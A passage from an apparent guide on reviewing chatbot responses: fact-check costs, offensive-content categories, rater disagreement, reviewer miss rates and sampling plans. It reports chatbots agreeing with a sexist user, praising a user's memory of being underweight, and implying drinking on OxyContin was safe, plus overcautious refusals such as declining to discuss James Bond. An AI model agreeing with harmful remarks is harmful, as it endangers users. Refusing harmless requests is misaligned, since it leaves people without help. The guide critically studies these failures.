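The team can store official wording separately and forbid the model to rewrite it. A person chooses the wording and confirms that it is current. Software can then compare the response with the stored text character by character, which is more reliable than asking a tired reviewer to spot a missing "or".

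### When to call an expert, and what a claim costs

Ordinary staff can check a claim when an authoritative source gives a plain answer, such as a price, a record or the date of an approval. They need an expert when they have to interpret the evidence, when two good sources disagree, or when a response could be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In the rheumatology study, two specialists reviewed 11 answers that a language model had flagged as potentially unsafe, and they agreed about only one. It stated that doctors could inject cortisone under the skin during a flare-up, which few people without medical training would have questioned.

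Experts should record a source too, since a doctor who learned about JAK inhibitors in 2020 could have approved the outdated answer from memory.

The cost of checking one claim is the minutes it takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly cost, divided by 60. Suppose a batch of 3,000 responses contains 800 different factual claims. There are fewer claims than responses because many responses make no claim, and a fact such as the pool's opening time may appear in dozens of them but needs only one check. The example below assumes that staff cost £20 an hour and experts £80.

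| Harm if wrong | Claims | Reviewer | Minutes per claim | Cost per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | Expert | 10 | £13.33 | £1,067 |
| Medium | 320 | Staff | 3 | £1.00 | £320 |
| Low | 400 | Staff | 1 | £0.33 | £133 |

The check takes 36 hours and costs £1,520, an average of £1.90 per claim. If the expert spent ten minutes on every claim instead, it would cost £10,667. The saving depends on ranking the claims correctly, because a dangerous claim ranked as harmless gets one minute from a person who may not understand it. An expert can reduce this risk by reading the ranked list before checking begins.

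If the 80 high-harm claims expire every three months, the expert has to recheck them three times in the first year. Starting from scratch each time would cost another £3,200. With a link to the right page and a note of what was there last time, the expert might need only two minutes per claim, and the three rounds would cost £640.

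## Checking for offensive content

The third question on the review form is whether the wording could offend, given the user's message. Reviewers can't look this up as they could a price, so they have to imagine how different people would take the response.

### What reviewers look for

A list of categories helps reviewers remember the main ways a response can offend. The examples below are lines that a model might write for the swimming pool's chatbot.

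| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Profanity | "It's damn busy on Saturdays." |
| Sexual content | "I bet you look great in a bikini." |
| Insults | "Even you could manage the shallow end." |
| Hate | "Nobody wants to share a lane with those people." |
| Threats | "Pay your fees by Friday or you'll regret it." |
| Stereotypes | "Mums usually prefer the gentle class." |

Only the first example contains a swear word. The categories overlap, but which one a reviewer picks hardly matters as long as the line is not released.

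Dinan and colleagues classify failures by what the chatbot does in the conversation. It may introduce offensive content itself, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 before the company shut it down. It may also agree with an offensive user, as another Microsoft chatbot, Zo, did when it replied "Heck women:(" to a user who claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work.

Finally, a chatbot may answer an emergency badly. In one test, a person taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the person took to mean that it was safe to drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death. Siri's reply was polite, so a fault like this belongs under the form's question about other faults. As with misplaced agreement, a reviewer can find it by reading the response together with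 the message that triggers it.

### Agreement with offensive comments

Whether "I agree completely" is harmless or offensive depends on the message before it.

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied how often people and language models agree with offensive comments in *Just Say No*. Their collection, ToxiChat, used 2,000 Reddit discussions, half chosen at random and half because software had rated the last comment as offensive. Two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, each added a reply to every discussion. Five crowd workers then marked which comments in each discussion were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the earlier ones. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it.

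People agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they replied to, but with only 13% of the inoffensive ones. The researchers suggest that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment tend to ignore it, so most of those who reply are on its side. Models trained on such conversations learn this pattern, and both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

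The developers of DialoGPT had removed conversations with offensive phrases from its training data. This got rid of most of the swearing, but the crowd workers still found 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive. Only about 3% of those contained a word from a list of profanities, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive comments.

These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But a set of approved responses can produce the same fault even if the model never agrees with anything hateful. Suppose the model writes "I agree completely!" in reply to a harmless message, and a reviewer approves it. The matching software could later send it to someone whose message has similar words but a very different meaning.

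### Testing each response against the worst message

A kindly worded response can be harmful, depending on what the user has said. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Tessa, a chatbot whose responses were written by people and which 2,409 people used. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one replied, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa's response began, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident".

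The team found such exchanges by reading transcripts, after users had seen them. It replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used software that classified the mood of a message to choose between responses. After making many of these changes, the team read another 26,305 lines from users and found only a few minor errors. But its reviewers spent less than two seconds per line, so they may have missed subtler errors.

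A team can look for these faults before release:

1. List the questions and groups of messages that lead to the response.
2. Write the worst message that the software might still put in one of those groups. Imagine a user who is hateful, grieving, in danger or very young.
3. Send that message to a test version of the chatbot to see whether the response appears.
4. If it does, reword the response or change the matching rule.

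| Response | Expected message | Worst message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I agree completely!" | "Swimming is the best exercise." | "Swimming is the best exercise. Shame about the foreigners in the pool." | "Swimming is great exercise." |
| "No worries, see you next week!" | "I can't come today." | "I can't come today. My mum died." | "Thanks for letting us know." |
| "Wow, keep it up!" | "I've lost three kilos." | "I've lost three kilos by not eating." | Send messages about not eating to a separate response on where to get help. |

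The first two changes limit the damage if the software misreads a message, but the response still lacks the sympathy that someone whose mother has died deserves. If the software can recognise such messages reliably, a separate response for them is better.

A language model can generate the user messages that would make a response most offensive. Goldfinch, the program that wrote responses for Chirpy Cardinal, already simulated users such as a lonely 70-year-old, and a team could add a bigot and a recently bereaved person. At half a minute per response, one reviewer could test a batch of 3,000 in 25 hours. It makes sense to start with praise, agreement, jokes and cheerful changes of subject, because their effect depends most on the user's mood. Factual responses such as "The pool opens at 7 a.m." are less urgent because they are unlikely to hurt anyone.

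The approved set also needs responses to abuse. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5–30% of users' messages to chatbots are abusive. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* describes two kinds of reply tested in the chatbot Chirpy Cardinal, which either politely avoided the topic or asked why the user had made the remark. Including the user's name made further abuse less likely when the chatbot avoided the topic, but more likely when it asked why. However, a reply that calms the user may still seem to condone the remark. The written rules should specify whether "Let's talk about something else" is an acceptable answer to a racist comment.

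### Names and dates that nobody read

A template can become offensive when software fills in its blanks. In 2014 the New England Patriots, an American football team, thanked fans on Twitter with automatically generated pictures of a team jersey with each fan's username on the back. One username was racist, and the team deleted the picture and apologised, according to ABC7 Chicago's *New England Patriots apologize for offensive tweet* (2014).

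A date can also make a message offensive. KFC's German branch used software that found notable days in a calendar and wrote promotions for them. In 2022 it sent customers a promotion for the anniversary of Kristallnacht, the Nazi attacks on Jews in November 1938. Fortune's *KFC blames Kristallnacht promotion on a bot* (2022) cites a BBC report that a person was supposed to check each message first. A team that relies on such a check should have the software hold every message until someone approves it.

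If a template fills its gap from a fixed list, a reviewer can check each entry against the template. For "Happy {holiday}! Come and celebrate with a swim", the reviewer would keep New Year's Day and delete Remembrance Day. Listing the days the template may use is safer than listing the days it may not, because if someone forgets a day, the chatbot just doesn't send a greeting for it.

Nobody can read in advance what users will type. A chatbot that starts with "Hi {name}!" will repeat a slur if a user enters one as a name. The simplest solution is to leave the name out. If the team wants to keep it, the software can use only names from an approved list and greet everyone else with "Hi!". A short list, however, will exclude many people with less common names.

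### What disagreement can reveal

When two reviewers disagree about whether a response is insulting, the team should find out why before treating the disagreement as an error. Unlike in a disagreement about a fact, such as a price, both reviewers may be right about how some users would react.

DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations from Google researchers, documents such disagreements in detail. The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the chatbot's last line in each of 350 conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 after removing careless work. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". They typically spent two minutes on a conversation. At that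 pace, two reviewers who each checked a full batch of 3,000 would need 200 hours in total.

In one conversation, the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Lynchings were killings by mobs, and in the United States many of the victims were Black. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of the 104 raters considered the reply unsafe, 35 considered it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% considered it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. If all the raters had been White, a majority vote would probably have approved the reply.

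Raters split less sharply on most conversations. Across all conversations, ethnicity alone made little clear difference to the ratings, but ethnicity and sex together did. White and South Asian women reported more problems than men of the same ethnicity, while East Asian women reported fewer.

More recent studies also find that a reviewer's background has a limited effect on their ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight collections of safety ratings. In six of them, the cultural region of a rater's country helped predict the ratings even after allowing for age, sex and, where known, ethnicity. About 10% of the items were probably unsafe to most raters from one cultural group but not to most from any other. With a stricter standard of certainty, this fell to about 3%. Age, sex and ethnicity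 together explained only about 5% of the variation between raters, and cultural region explained a similar share.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined four collections of ratings of harmful online comments. Neither the rater's age nor sex consistently predicted the ratings by itself. The combination of rater and comment mattered more. In one collection, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Studies of AI-generated images also give mixed results. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher harm scores than men. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), ethnic groups differed significantly, but the largest difference between age groups in perceived harm to oneself was tiny. A rater from Generation Z had a 50.3% chance of giving a higher score than one from Generation X.

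A team can't assume that one woman or one 70-year-old speaks for everyone like them, but it can choose reviewers to suit the responses. For example, Maurer and colleagues recommend that many women from different backgrounds judge texts containing slurs against women.

Some disagreement between raters comes from poor work. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who gave the same answer over and over, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed with others unusually often. They read these raters' answers before removing anyone. Reading them matters because the rater who disagrees most may be careless or may be the only one who understands an insult.

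### Three rules for reaching a verdict

Suppose the pool's chatbot has three new responses about a class for older swimmers. Five staff and five swimmers over 60 read them. The swimmers named their own group "The Old Crocks".

| Response | Staff who object | Swimmers who object | Majority of staff | Any objection from staff | Majority of swimmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At your age, it's best to take things slowly." | 1 | 4 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
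| "The water's bloody cold before eight!" | 1 | 0 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| "The Old Crocks meet on Tuesdays." | 3 | 0 | Reject | Reject | Accept |

A majority vote prevents one unusually sensitive reviewer from removing jokes that most reviewers accept, but it can also overrule the only person who sees a problem. Saakyan and colleagues describe an online comment that called the Catholic Church disgusting. None of the eight raters from one cultural group found it harmful, but all five from a more traditional group did. The comment would pass a majority vote, eight to five.

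The experts who rated DICES were also much stricter than the crowd. In 30% of the 350 conversations, the experts' verdict was unsafe and the crowd's majority verdict was safe. The reverse happened in only 4%. The experts may not always have been right, and the conversations were far more provocative than an ordinary batch. Still, a team shouldn't expect a majority of ordinary readers to apply a strict written policy.

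Rejecting a response after any objection protects people whom the majority overlooks. Dinan and colleagues describe a similar idea from design research, the "value dam", which rules out an option if even a few people strongly oppose it. The drawback is that the number of needless rejections grows with the number of reviewers:

**share of sound responses rejected = 1 − (1 − false alarm rate)ⁿ**

Here *n* is the number of reviewers, and the formula assumes that they make mistakes independently. If a batch has 2,910 sound responses and each reviewer has a 2% false alarm rate, two reviewers would together reject about 115 of them, and ten would reject about 532. Requiring two objections, as Baheti and colleagues did with their five crowd workers, is a compromise. In a check of 40 discussions, the resulting labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator.

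A panel of the chatbot's users knows things that staff can only guess, such as whether "Old Crocks" is an insult. When users can't take part, people close to them may be the best substitute. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, recruited 30 parents and told raters to judge from the viewpoint of the people at risk. When a second parent rated 30 of the items, the two parents agreed on 78%. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), raters from the same country also disagreed about what suited children there, so a panel still needs a voting rule.

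Experts also disagree. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians judged chatbots' replies to teenagers about mental health. They still had real differences after two calibration rounds, with an agreement score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A team can combine the three rules by separating harm from taste. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI systems in several languages, had local raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately. In a chatbot review, one objection could stop a response if the reviewer can describe a user it would hurt. A majority could decide matters of taste, such as whether to allow "bloody". If a response is hard to replace or concerns a particular group, a panel from that group should decide.

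### Tactless lines, slang and later events

People who read the whole exchange can catch faults in a reply that contains no offensive words. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces a DICES conversation in which the user gives short answers and says they are fine. The chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Each word is harmless, but the reply sounds sulky, and a reviewer who looks only for the six categories might approve it. The rating instructions in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) list dismissive or insensitive treatment of serious topics as a separate kind of harm, and a review team's rules could do the same.

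Reviewers miss offensive content that they don't know enough to recognise. "Put your fanny pack in a locker" is ordinary American English, but "fanny" is a vulgar word for the female genitals in Britain. Coded language is even harder to spot, because its users want outsiders to miss it. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 to mean "Heil Hitler", so a reviewer who doesn't know this may see nothing wrong with it in a username.

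*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) found that people aged 18 to 24 best tracked the severity of toxic online comments, as judged by the other raters. One possible reason is that they knew the slang on the websites the comments came from. A chatbot for teenagers should therefore have some young reviewers, and a Spanish-language chatbot should have reviewers from the countries where its users live.

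Reviewers can't foresee every change in language or in the news, so a response they approve may become offensive later. For example, a swimming pool's chatbot might describe the timetable with the weak joke "You'll be drowning in choice!" A reviewer would be right to approve it, but if someone later drowned at the pool, the team would have to be able to find and remove the response the same day.

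### Rejecting too much

Too much caution also causes problems. *CASPR* (2021) describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa Prize that frustrated users by refusing to talk about James Bond because "bond" is a financial term. According to *Viola* (2021), another team's offence filter flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart". A tired reviewer who reacts to single words can make the same mistakes as this software.

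Reviewers make a more serious mistake when they reject every response that mentions a group people often insult. Dinan and colleagues report that collections of offensive language often associate the names of such groups, and African American English, with offence. If reviewers for a swimming pool's chatbot reject every response that mentions disability, a wheelchair user who asks about the pool hoist will get an apology instead of an answer. The chatbot will then serve that person worst, even though none of the text was offensive.

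It helps to require reviewers to state what is offensive about each response they reject, for example "suggests that Muslim women are a nuisance at the pool" rather than "mentions Muslims". The team can also count rejections by subject. If reviewers reject 2% of responses about opening times and 30% of those about women-only sessions, someone should reread the rejected responses about women-only sessions, because the model may have written them badly or the reviewers may be avoiding the subject.

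### Reducing the strain on reviewers

Reading abuse can harm people. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health. Someone reviewing a swimming pool's chatbot will see far less disturbing material, since most of the responses are about prices and lockers. But reviewers have to read abuse deliberately when they test responses against the worst message a user might send, and those reviewing a mental health chatbot will also read about self-harm.

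The reviewers who understand an insult best are often its targets. A team that asks Black reviewers to handle all the racist messages gets better judgements, but gives those reviewers the most painful part of the work. The team should ask for volunteers, pay them for the extra work and let anyone skip an item without explaining why.

Reviewers can often judge a response from a summary of the user's message, without reading the abusive text. For example, "The user insults Muslims and asks the chatbot to agree" is enough to show that "I agree completely!" is unacceptable. The full wording is needed only to test the matching software or judge an unfamiliar slur, and one person can do that for the whole team.

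Short sessions also help. Chan and colleagues divided Tessa's transcripts so that each reviewer had at most about two hours of reading a month. A team with a whole batch to finish can't keep the hours that low, but it can mix the distressing items with ordinary ones and limit how many each person reads in a day. This may also improve the review, because someone who has just read 50 vicious insults may no longer notice a mild one.

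## How many faults reviewers miss and how to estimate them

Even careful reviewers approve some faulty responses. A team can't count the faults that every reviewer missed, but it can estimate how many remain and use that estimate to decide whether to keep reviewing.

### Doctors and crowd workers reading model-written text

The experiment most like a batch review is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

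In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed drafts containing four errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

The study included only four errors, so the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. But it gives little reason to expect better results from a batch of chatbot responses. The researchers suspect that the doctors relaxed because most drafts were sound, and an even larger share would be sound in a batch where only 3% of responses had faults. A reviewer who caught a third of the 90 faults in the illustrative batch of 3,000 would miss 60.

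Confident wording may also make reviewers miss errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They told the models to write some responses cautiously and others authoritatively. Crowd workers looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves.

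| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses had the most errors in this table, but the crowd workers marked the fewest errors in them. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their verdicts may be biased. The models are also old, but a current model can still state a wrong price confidently.

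Lack of time is a likelier explanation for the crowd workers' results than carelessness. The workers earned £0.60 for each pair of responses they checked, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. The evidence against carelessness comes from an earlier part of the study, where the researchers slipped in responses that belonged to a different request, and the workers scored these lower more than 97% of the time.

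Later results for people with more expertise, such as Biro's doctors and Cecil and Freedman's annotators, whose catch rate was about 20%, are no more reassuring.

Catch rates for other kinds of text vary more widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published catch rates for omissions. In one study, clinicians with the source document in front of them caught 50.4% of omissions, a figure Fox and colleagues consider optimistic. In another, 12 radiologists looked for missing words, an easier task, and individually caught between 42% and 92% of them.

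Review can also work well. *For the record*, a survey of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Those errors were common, though, which gave reviewers good reason to keep looking.

### Rare targets in X-rays and other images

Experiments on visual search suggest that making targets rarer causes people to miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues tested people on an artificial version of airport baggage screening. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

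*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separately analysed how well people distinguish targets from other items and how much evidence they want before they report a target. People wanted much more evidence when targets were rare, but rarity had no clear effect on how well they distinguished them. Professionals showed the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

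The experiments used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and single letters. Reading sentences is a different task, so the 30% miss rate does not predict how many faults a reviewer will miss. A similar shift is still plausible for clear-cut faults such as a wrong price. After 200 sound responses, a reviewer who half remembers a different price may assume the response is right and not check the leaflet.

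When offensive content is rare, reviewers could reject too much rather than too little. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted items that differed by degree, with no clear line between categories. When one category became rare and nobody told people whether they were right, they began to include milder cases in it. A reviewer who rarely sees an insult may likewise start to reject harmless teasing.

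Trust in software also affects how people read images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Reviewers who find that the first hundred responses in a batch are good may similarly miss faults in later ones.

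### What a second reviewer adds

Adding a second reviewer is the usual response to missed faults. If a batch contains 90 faults and one reviewer catches 80% of them, 18 remain. If a second reviewer also catches 80%, and the two miss faults independently, an average of 3.6 will remain.

Reviewers rarely miss faults independently, because some faults are harder than others for everyone to catch. Suppose that 72 of the 90 faults are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other 18 are hard and each reviewer catches only 20%. One reviewer then catches an average of 68.4 easy faults and 3.6 hard ones. That total of 72 is still 80% of the faults, but a second reviewer catches far fewer of the faults the first one missed than if all the faults were equally hard.

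| | Left after one reviewer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 faults equally hard | 18 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 72 easy and 18 hard | 18 | 11.7 | 9.2 |

Nearly all of the 11.7 remaining faults are hard to catch. A third reviewer with the same weaknesses would spend 50 hours on the batch and catch an average of 2.5 more.

Omissions are likely to be among the faults that are hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. People may miss different kinds of errors. Fox and colleagues note that doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught few of either.

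A second reviewer helps far more if their weaknesses differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer again catches 95% of the easy faults and 20% of the hard ones, but the second catches 80% of both. Each catches the same share of faults overall, but together they miss only 3.6 faults. For a swimming pool's chatbot, a lifeguard and someone who has never visited the pool might make a better pair than two lifeguards. An automated filter can also serve as the second reviewer.

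### Estimating from the overlap

Two reviewers' results can give an estimate of how many faults the batch contained:

**estimated faults = A's finds × B's finds ÷ shared finds**

Ecologists use the same calculation to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For reviewers, the share of A's finds that B also found estimates the share of all faults that B finds. Dividing the number of faults B found by that share gives an estimate of the total.

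Suppose there are 90 faults, and two reviewers each find 72 of them. If they miss faults independently, 57.6 faults on average will be found by both. The estimate of the total is then 72 × 72 ÷ 57.6 = 90, which is correct. Together the reviewers have found 72 + 72 − 57.6 = 86.4 different faults, so they have both missed 3.6.

The method underestimates how many faults remain when some are easy to find and others hard. The two reviewers still find 72 each, but they share 65.7, because both find nearly all the easy ones. The estimated total falls to 72 × 72 ÷ 65.7 = 78.9. Since they have found 78.3 different faults, fewer than one appears to remain, when the true average is 11.7. The formula's estimate of each reviewer's skill rises with their agreement, but here they agree so often because they miss the same faults.

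False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If each reviewer also marks 2% of the 2,910 sound responses, each has about 130 marks instead of 72, but very few of the extra marks fall on the same responses. With all the marks included, the formula gives an estimate of about 288 faults. Someone therefore has to confirm each fault before the team counts it. The reviewers must also work without seeing each other's verdicts, because copying increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

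When reviewers have the same weaknesses, the team should treat the estimate of remaining faults as a minimum. The team should keep reading if the estimate is, say, 40, but if it is zero, the team needs another kind of evidence before it stops.

### Planting faults to measure the catch rate

A team can measure a reviewer's catch rate by adding faults that it already knows about:

1. Copy 50 sound responses and put one fault in each copy, such as a changed price, an invented service or a missing warning.
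2. Have a second person confirm that each copy really is faulty and still reads naturally.
3. Mix the copies into the batch and keep a list of them that the reviewers can't see.
4. After the review, count how many the reviewers caught.
5. Remove all 50 copies before anyone signs off the batch, including those the reviewers caught and edited.

The second step can be harder than it seems. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, but their checks confirmed only 71 of the removals. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Chatbot responses are shorter and less repetitive, but an awkward gap could still show reviewers that a fault was planted.

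If a reviewer catches 40 of the 50 planted faults, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If the same reviewer found 72 real faults, a catch rate of 80% means the batch contained 72 ÷ 0.8 = 90, so 18 remain. At 89% about nine remain, and at 67% about 35. A team that would release the batch with nine faults left but not with 35 needs to plant more faults to narrow this range.

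The estimate also depends on how closely the planted faults resemble the real ones. If a team plants only easy faults and the reviewer catches 95% of them, the same calculation gives an estimate of four remaining real faults, even if there are 18. Planted faults are better based on real ones from earlier batches than invented. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how well the mix of errors planted in the psychology papers matches that in real papers.

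The team should also look at the results by type of fault. If the 50 include ten omissions and the reviewer catches two, the interval for the catch rate on omissions runs from about 6% to 51%. That is too wide to calculate how many real omissions remain, but catching only two of ten is good reason to have someone reread the responses where an omission could hurt a user.

### Reading a random sample after review

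Suppose a team draws 300 approved responses at random, and a careful reader who did not review them finds no faults. Other approved responses might still be faulty. If 1% of all approved responses were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faults about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 1% are faulty, or about 30 responses in a batch of 3,000.

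Statisticians call this the rule of three, because dividing 3 by the number of clean responses gives the limit. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies it to AI-written drafts. To show that no more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer has to check 352 of them and find no faults. One fault in a sample of 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, or 47 responses in the batch.

The rule covers only faults that the reader of the sample would notice. If that person catches a third of faults, as the doctors in Biro's study did on average, the limit rises from 1% to 3%, or 90 faulty responses, which is as many as the illustrative batch had before review. The sample therefore needs the team's best reader, with plenty of time and the source text open.

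Even a perfect reader can check a sample and find no faults when some remain among the other approved responses. If 18 faults remain among about 2,900 approved responses, roughly one sample in seven will contain none of them.

### When reading only a sample is defensible

Teams that read only a sample of a batch can use acceptance sampling to decide whether the whole batch passes. The US military first used the method to judge deliveries of equipment. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to checking the labels that people add to machine learning training data.

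The team first decides how many faults it would tolerate and how many would be unacceptable. It then chooses a sample size and a maximum number of faults in the sample. One possible plan is to read 300 of the 3,000 responses and pass the batch if no more than five are faulty. If the reader catches every fault in the sample, the plan works as follows:

| Faults in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
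|---|---|
| 30 (1%) | 93% |
| 60 (2%) | 44% |
| 90 (3%) | 10% |

Two reviewers would need ten hours to read the sample, compared with 100 for the batch. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer items than estimating the error rate with the same statistical guarantees. It needs fewer because the team learns only whether the batch passes, not what its error rate is.

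Reading in two stages can save more time. The team could read 150 responses first, pass the batch if at most one is faulty, and fail it if more than five are. If two to five are faulty, the team would read another 150 and pass the batch if no more than five of the 300 are faulty. A batch with 30 faults would pass after the first stage about 55% of the time. However, a batch with 90 faults would pass about 13% of the time instead of 10%.

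A batch that fails needs a full review or new instructions for the model. Drawing another sample is not enough, because each new sample gives a faulty batch another chance to pass. Under the first plan, a batch with 90 faults has about a 41% chance of passing at least once if it is sampled five separate times.

The sample also needs to be random and drawn from the whole batch, because checking only responses that look suspicious won't show how common faults are in the rest. Faults can also cluster, as they did in the conversations about Monet, where errors were far more common for some paintings than others. If the batch covers 20 subjects, the team should therefore sample from each.

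When a team passes a batch this way, it releases about 2,700 responses that nobody has read. In a batch with 30 faults, the sample will contain three on average, and the other 27 will reach users. This is defensible for remarks about pizza or a guard's lines in a video game, where a fault does little harm and the team can remove it after a complaint, but not for advice on asthma attacks or drug doses, where one fault may hurt someone.

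Between those extremes, the team can compare the time spent checking with the time that missed errors would take to deal with later. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that has one, and ten more to repair it. A missed error takes 600 minutes of work later. With those figures, checking isn't worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. The calculation works for a wrong opening time that leads to complaints and refunds, but there is no sensible figure for an injury.

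Sampling is easier to justify after a full review, as a check on the reviewers. The team can also sample minor edits, as long as somebody reads every edit to a response that could cause harm.

### Short sessions, planted faults and separate passes

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce misses in visual search, mostly without success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tested, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that helped people find rare targets was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

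The evidence for short sessions is indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This makes regular breaks sensible, but it doesn't establish how long a session should be. A limit of two hours a day would spread each reviewer's 50 hours over 25 working days, which the team needs to allow for in its schedule.

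There is more direct evidence for planting faults, although it again comes from images. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, the students found more targets in the ordinary trials, with hardly any false alarms. It made no clear difference whether the extra trials came in one block or were spread throughout.

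Further experiments showed that the benefit depended on how often the extra trials contained the same kind of target. The benefit seemed to come from people believing that targets were more common, not just from the feedback. This suggests that planting wrong prices in chatbot responses may help reviewers notice other wrong prices but do little to help them notice missing warnings.

The number of planted faults matters too. Becker and colleagues' extra trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to as much as 25%. Adding 50 faults to the batch of 3,000 raises the prevalence only from 3% to 4.6%, which a reviewer might not notice. Raising it to 10% would take about 233 planted faults and add nearly eight hours of reading for two reviewers, but it would also make the estimated catch rate more precise.

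Airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. In a simulation of breast cancer screening, however, planted targets did not improve cancer detection over double screening, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. A team with few hours to spare should therefore not drop its second reviewer to make time for planting faults.

Caruso and colleagues found that people demanded even more evidence before reporting a rare target when they received feedback after every trial. Most of that feedback confirms that they were right to report nothing, which reminds them how rare targets are. A team can avoid this by telling reviewers about the planted faults they missed, without confirming each sound response they accepted.

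Managers should also be careful about telling reviewers how good the model is. Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in drafts. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. People may respond differently, but the radiologists who had just seen ten correct suggestions also relied too much on the next ones.

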